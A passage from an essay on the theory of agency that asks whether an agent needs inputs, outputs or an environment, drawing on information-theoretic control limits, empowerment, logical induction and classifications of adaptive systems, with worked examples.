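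The table of local rules shows why Alice can still put her own events in order. When Bob and Charlie copy, Alice receives 0 whether she copies or reverses. In general, as long as the others keep their rules, nothing Alice does can change the bit she receives, so she can treat it as settled before she acts. She can't distinguish the process from one round of Hutter's loop, with a percept followed by an action. The same is true for Bob and for Charlie, although no single order of events fits all three.

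Garrabrant's definitions give the same result without mentioning time. In the table of 64 combinations, Alice can observe the bit she receives, because her four rules cover every way of responding to it, and she controls the bit she sends. Garrabrant's arrow between what an agent observes and what it controls therefore runs from her input to her output. The same holds separately for Bob and for Charlie, even though the three share no order of events.

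## Whether an agent needs an outside world, inputs and outputs

Alice, Bob and Charlie have no shared order of events, but each still receives a bit, sends a bit and has the other two in its surroundings. The hidden coin example showed that an input can be valuable, but not whether an agent could exist without inputs, outputs or an outside world. The simplest way to answer that is to remove them one at a time.

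### An agent that cannot see

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, treat control as reducing uncertainty about a system's final state. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has 0.

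Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent can either leave it alone or press a button that reverses it. If the agent can't see the lamp, nothing it does helps, because the lamp remains equally likely to be on or off. If it can see the lamp, it can press the button only when the lamp is on, so that the lamp always ends up off. An agent that also has an "off" button doesn't need to see the lamp:

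| What the agent can do | Most uncertainty it can remove blind | Most it can remove with perfect sight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lamp or reverse it | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Leave it, reverse it or turn it off | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the agent with only the reversing button leaves the lamp off in 90% of cases. 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the agent has removed 0.53 bits, exactly as much information as the sensor supplies about the lamp.

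Touchette and Lloyd prove that this is the most such a sensor could contribute. An agent that senses I bits of information about a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most B + I, where B is the most that any blind action could remove. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, their longer paper, gives a proof with a simple idea behind it:

1. Once the agent has made an observation, it is in the same position as a blind agent that started with less uncertainty.
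2. Its action can therefore remove at most B bits of the uncertainty that the observation left.
3. On average, the observation accounts for I bits, so an onlooker who knew what the agent had observed would find at most B + I bits removed in total.
4. An onlooker who didn't know would be at least as uncertain about the result, so the reduction can't be greater for them.

In the longer paper, B covers every possible starting point, and the limit depends on this. Suppose a sheep is equally likely to be in any of four fields, two to the east and two to the west, and a farmer can send a dog to one side, where it will pen the sheep if the sheep is there. Sending the dog east without knowing where the sheep is reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. If someone tells the farmer which side the sheep is on, the dog always pens it and no uncertainty remains. One bit of information has improved the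 reduction by 1.5 bits, from 0.5 to 2. This doesn't break the limit, because a blind action could remove a whole bit if the sheep were certain to be in one of the two eastern fields, with either equally likely, so B is at least 1.

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, concludes that if something reduces uncertainty by more than any blind policy could, it must have information about its environment. It needn't have a detailed model, however. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that "the world is its own best model", but notes that successful systems may still rely on implicit models.

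How much an agent needs to sense depends on its actions. A handbrake works the same way whatever the car is doing, so it requires no sensing. But in a chaotic system, small differences grow, and every available action may spread the possible states further apart. If each action doubled the range of possible positions, an agent would have to sense at least one bit per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller that held a chaotic system near an unstable point for 100 steps. The instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

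Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that agency presupposes control, and that control comes from learning. If so, every agent needs inputs. But a machine with a lamp's "off" button and a built-in rule for pressing it controls the lamp completely, even if it has never observed a lamp, much like the machine that guesses the coin from built-in odds.

An agent can also remove uncertainty without achieving its goal. If the sensor is always wrong, the agent that wants the lamp off leaves it on every time, which removes a full bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than low entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a more general family of cost functions.

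### An agent that cannot act

The corresponding measure for outputs is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open at the moment, because it gives them more options. Empowerment measures such options by the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later inputs:

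𝔈 = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and I(A; S) is the number of bits that S carries about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions.

Suppose an agent can press a key or not, and a light is supposed to come on only if it does. In 10% of cases the light does the opposite. The best distribution is to press half the time, which makes the light equally likely to be on or off, an uncertainty of 1 bit. Someone who knew what the agent had done would still be uncertain whether the light had responded correctly. Subtracting that uncertainty gives

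𝔈 = 1 − (0.9 log₂ 1/0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 1/0.1) = 1 − (0.137 + 0.332) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The figure matches the one for the faulty lamp sensor because both channels have the same error rate, although one runs from the agent and the other towards it. Other error rates give different values:

| How often the light does the opposite | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
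| 50% | 0 bits |
| Always | 1 bit |

A light that always does the opposite is as good as one that never does, because the agent can allow for the reversal.

In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. In one of Salge and colleagues' examples, an agent in a maze can move in four directions or stay still, and it senses only its location. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits. If it is walled in on all four sides, it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is zero.

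Empowerment can also depend on what the agent knows. In the earlier example of the lamp with the reversing button, the agent might see the lamp only after acting. If it doesn't know how the lamp started, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment is zero even though the button works perfectly. If it does know, its empowerment is 1 bit. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* counts only the sequences of actions that a system has the resources to carry out. If the resulting empowerment is close to zero and checks rule out an artefact, the paper concludes that the system has no real action channel.

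Most of this work assumes the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on what the agent has observed. Salge and colleagues mention an example in which such feedback increases empowerment.

### Is an observer with no empowerment an agent?

Salge and colleagues write that, from the perspective of empowerment, having no empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death. This is a reasonable warning for a robot that needs to keep its options open, but it is too strict as a test of agency. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but its sensors can't detect where the box is. The robot still moves the box. Likewise, someone may plant an acorn for people who will be alive in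 a hundred years. She will never see the oak, so it adds nothing to her empowerment, but planting the acorn is clearly something she does.

Zero empowerment therefore means that an agent's actions make no difference that it can perceive, though they may make one that it can't. A harder case is an observer whose actions affect nothing in her surroundings, such as a completely paralysed person who can see and hear. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) hold that a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body can't carry out its intentions. That seems right, because she would move if someone repaired her nerves. She can also decide to recite a poem in her head, which changes what she thinks next.

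Suppose the observer lost these abilities too, so that nothing she could do would change even her own thoughts. All her rows in one of Savage's tables would be identical, and Garrabrant and colleagues would count them as a single option, so she would have nothing to choose between. Agents therefore seem to need an output in the weak sense that at least two of their options lead to different outcomes. The difference may be entirely inside the agent, and the agent needn't perceive it.

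Having empowerment doesn't make something an agent either. The calculation assumes that actions can vary freely, regardless of how the system actually selects them. The procedure that prints the digits of √e would have positive empowerment if it had a camera pointed at the page, because different digits would produce different images, but it would never use this channel to achieve anything.

### Only one possible environment

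An agent may have an environment that gives it nothing to find out. If the person with the umbrella lives where it always rains, her table has one column:

| Option | Rain |
|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain |
| Don't carry | no umbrella, rain |

She still has a choice, and she controls whether she has an umbrella. But the weather has zero entropy, so she could learn nothing about it from a sensor. The environment only determines what each option leads to.

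Even this role doesn't require anything outside the agent. A being that is the only thing in existence could decide whether to think of an odd or an even number, and the two possible worlds would differ only in its thoughts. We could still write a table with one column, which would represent only the fact that each decision has its usual result. Deleting that column would leave no worlds in the table. The definition of control would then be empty, since every option would guarantee every property and its opposite. Mathematically, an agent therefore needs possible outcomes, even if nothing exists outside it.

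Physics makes it harder for an agent to do without surroundings. An "off" button takes the lamp from two possible states to one, but the basic laws don't allow two states of everything involved to merge into one. Touchette and Lloyd explain that if a blind controller reduces a system's entropy, the entropy of the controller and the environment must rise by at least as much. A solitary being that cleared one thought to make room for the next would have nowhere outside itself to put this entropy, so it could perhaps act for a while, but not indefinitely. A network made up entirely of agents, like Ann and Bob, avoids this difficulty only because each agent is part of another's surroundings.

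### A reasoner built within logic

Mathematics is a less fanciful example of a single possible environment. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. For example, it might give a 10% probability to the claim that a particular, very distant digit of π is 7, until it has had time to compute it.

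The reasoner proceeds in numbered "days". Each day, a separate process adds to a list of proved theorems, and the reasoner issues new probabilities in response. Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices at which imaginary traders can buy and sell bets. The reasoner is good if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

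Each of these days is a stage of computation. Like the ticks of a conscious agent's counter, the days have an order and a direction but no duration. The whole sequence of probabilities is also a mathematical object, and it exists in whatever sense numbers do, even if nobody computes it. Carrying out the reasoning takes time, but the definition requires only the order of the stages.

The case also shows that an agent with only one possible environment can still have something to find out, contrary to what the umbrella example assumed. The reasoner learns a digit of π, even though the digit couldn't have been different. Touchette and Lloyd's measure doesn't count this kind of learning, because it uses the probabilities of the digit itself and leaves out the work of calculating them. Those probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the digit has no entropy and no observation can supply information about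 it.

clem, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group, describes logical induction as constructing an agent entirely within logic. "Reasoner" seems a better word. It has inputs, the theorems, and outputs, the probabilities, but its outputs have no effect on which theorems come next. It also doesn't select its probabilities in order to bring anything about. If someone connected it to a machine that used the probabilities to place bets, the combination would be a much better candidate for an agent.

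clem uses the example to compare three starting points for a theory of agency. The "natural" one takes physical time for granted and has to explain how individual organisms came to exist. The "rational" one, which includes logical induction, starts with standards of good reasoning and deduces what an agent must be like. An "unnatural" one assumes that there are individuals, and physical time then "becomes something that must be explained". clem doesn't say this about logical induction, and finds it confusing how the unnatural starting point relates to the rational one. The remark therefore identifies an open problem without offering a theory. Logical induction doesn't solve it, because an order of computational stages doesn't explain why clocks and planets share a physical time.

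### What successful regulation requires

Something that responds to unpredictable events needs more than a sequence of thoughts. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, calculate how much information one such task requires. In each trial, a fair coin sets a challenge of 0 or 1. A sensor registers the challenge, and an internal link passes the signal to an action, which produces a response. The trial succeeds if the response matches the challenge.

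If the responses are wrong with probability ε, and ε is less than half, each of the three links must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. This is because a response can't contain more information about the challenge than the weakest link carries. For example, a success rate of 78.8% requires at least 0.25 bits in every link.

LuValle and colleagues then show that information isn't enough. They simulate two controllers whose sensor, internal link and action have error rates of 10%, 5% and 10%. The controllers are identical except that one reverses its action. Each faces 100,000 challenges:

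| | Sensor | Internal link | Action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective controller | 0.53 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.53 bits | 78.8% |
| Inverting controller | 0.53 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.53 bits | 21.2% |

A third controller, which ignores its sensor, succeeds about half the time, so the inverting controller does worse than one that uses no information. Measuring how much information passes through the links could not distinguish the inverting controller from the corrective one, because the difference is in how their responses relate to the goal.

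A larger experiment supports a similar point using systems with no task to perform. LuValle and colleagues simulated a ring of 210 cells that switch on and off, with one rule for a group of ten cells and another for the remaining 200. They flipped single cells and recorded whether the change crossed the boundary between the groups and whether changes inside the smaller group persisted. In 1,625 of 2,000 pairs of rules, some influence crossed the boundary on average and some persisted inside. Influence ran mainly outwards in 36% of the pairs and mainly inwards in 45%, but neither direction indicates agency. The corrective controller in the coin task regulates successfully even though its links to and from its environment carry equal amounts of information.

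The requirement for information is also conditional. LuValle and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply if the challenges are predictable, if one response works for all of them, or if the challenge can influence the response by another route. For example, a tortoise's shell protects it from a bite it didn't see coming, and an "off" button works on a lamp the agent can't see. The theorem shows what an agent needs for this kind of task, but gives no reason to think that every agent faces one.

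### Rules that change with experience

Kagan and colleagues look for a necessary condition that applies to all agents. They object that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because the best poker player may lose through bad luck and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Their preprint therefore classifies systems by how they process inputs over time:

- Class I systems respond directly to the current input and have no memory. A simple reflex is an example.
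- Class II systems can transform their inputs and remember past ones, but always by the same rule. An electrical filter is an example.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own earlier activity.

Kagan and colleagues simulate examples and compare the systems' memory and adaptivity over time. On their account, only Class III systems can be agents, but not all of them are. A riverbed suggests why. Its response to water changes with its history, because earlier flows carve the bed that channels later ones, but it isn't trying to do anything. Kagan and colleagues distinguish this kind of adaptation from learning, in which a system changes in pursuit of a goal or reward.

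It is less clear that the condition is necessary. A chess computer with a fixed program belongs to Class II at most, although it selects moves to win. An agent that makes a single choice has no time to change its rule. Kagan and colleagues say any potential agent must receive information from outside through some sensory mechanism. They infer this from systems that clearly can be agents, all of which have an environment that affects them. Their evidence doesn't rule out unusual agents such as the machine that makes one blind guess.

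A system's class also depends on how someone describes it. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. A program that learns to recognize faces seems to belong in Class III because it changes how it responds to pictures. But its learning procedure is fixed, and one could count everything it has learned as memory, which would put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel's view because it makes agency "a property of perspective", but their own classification requires someone to decide where a system's memory ends and its rule begins.
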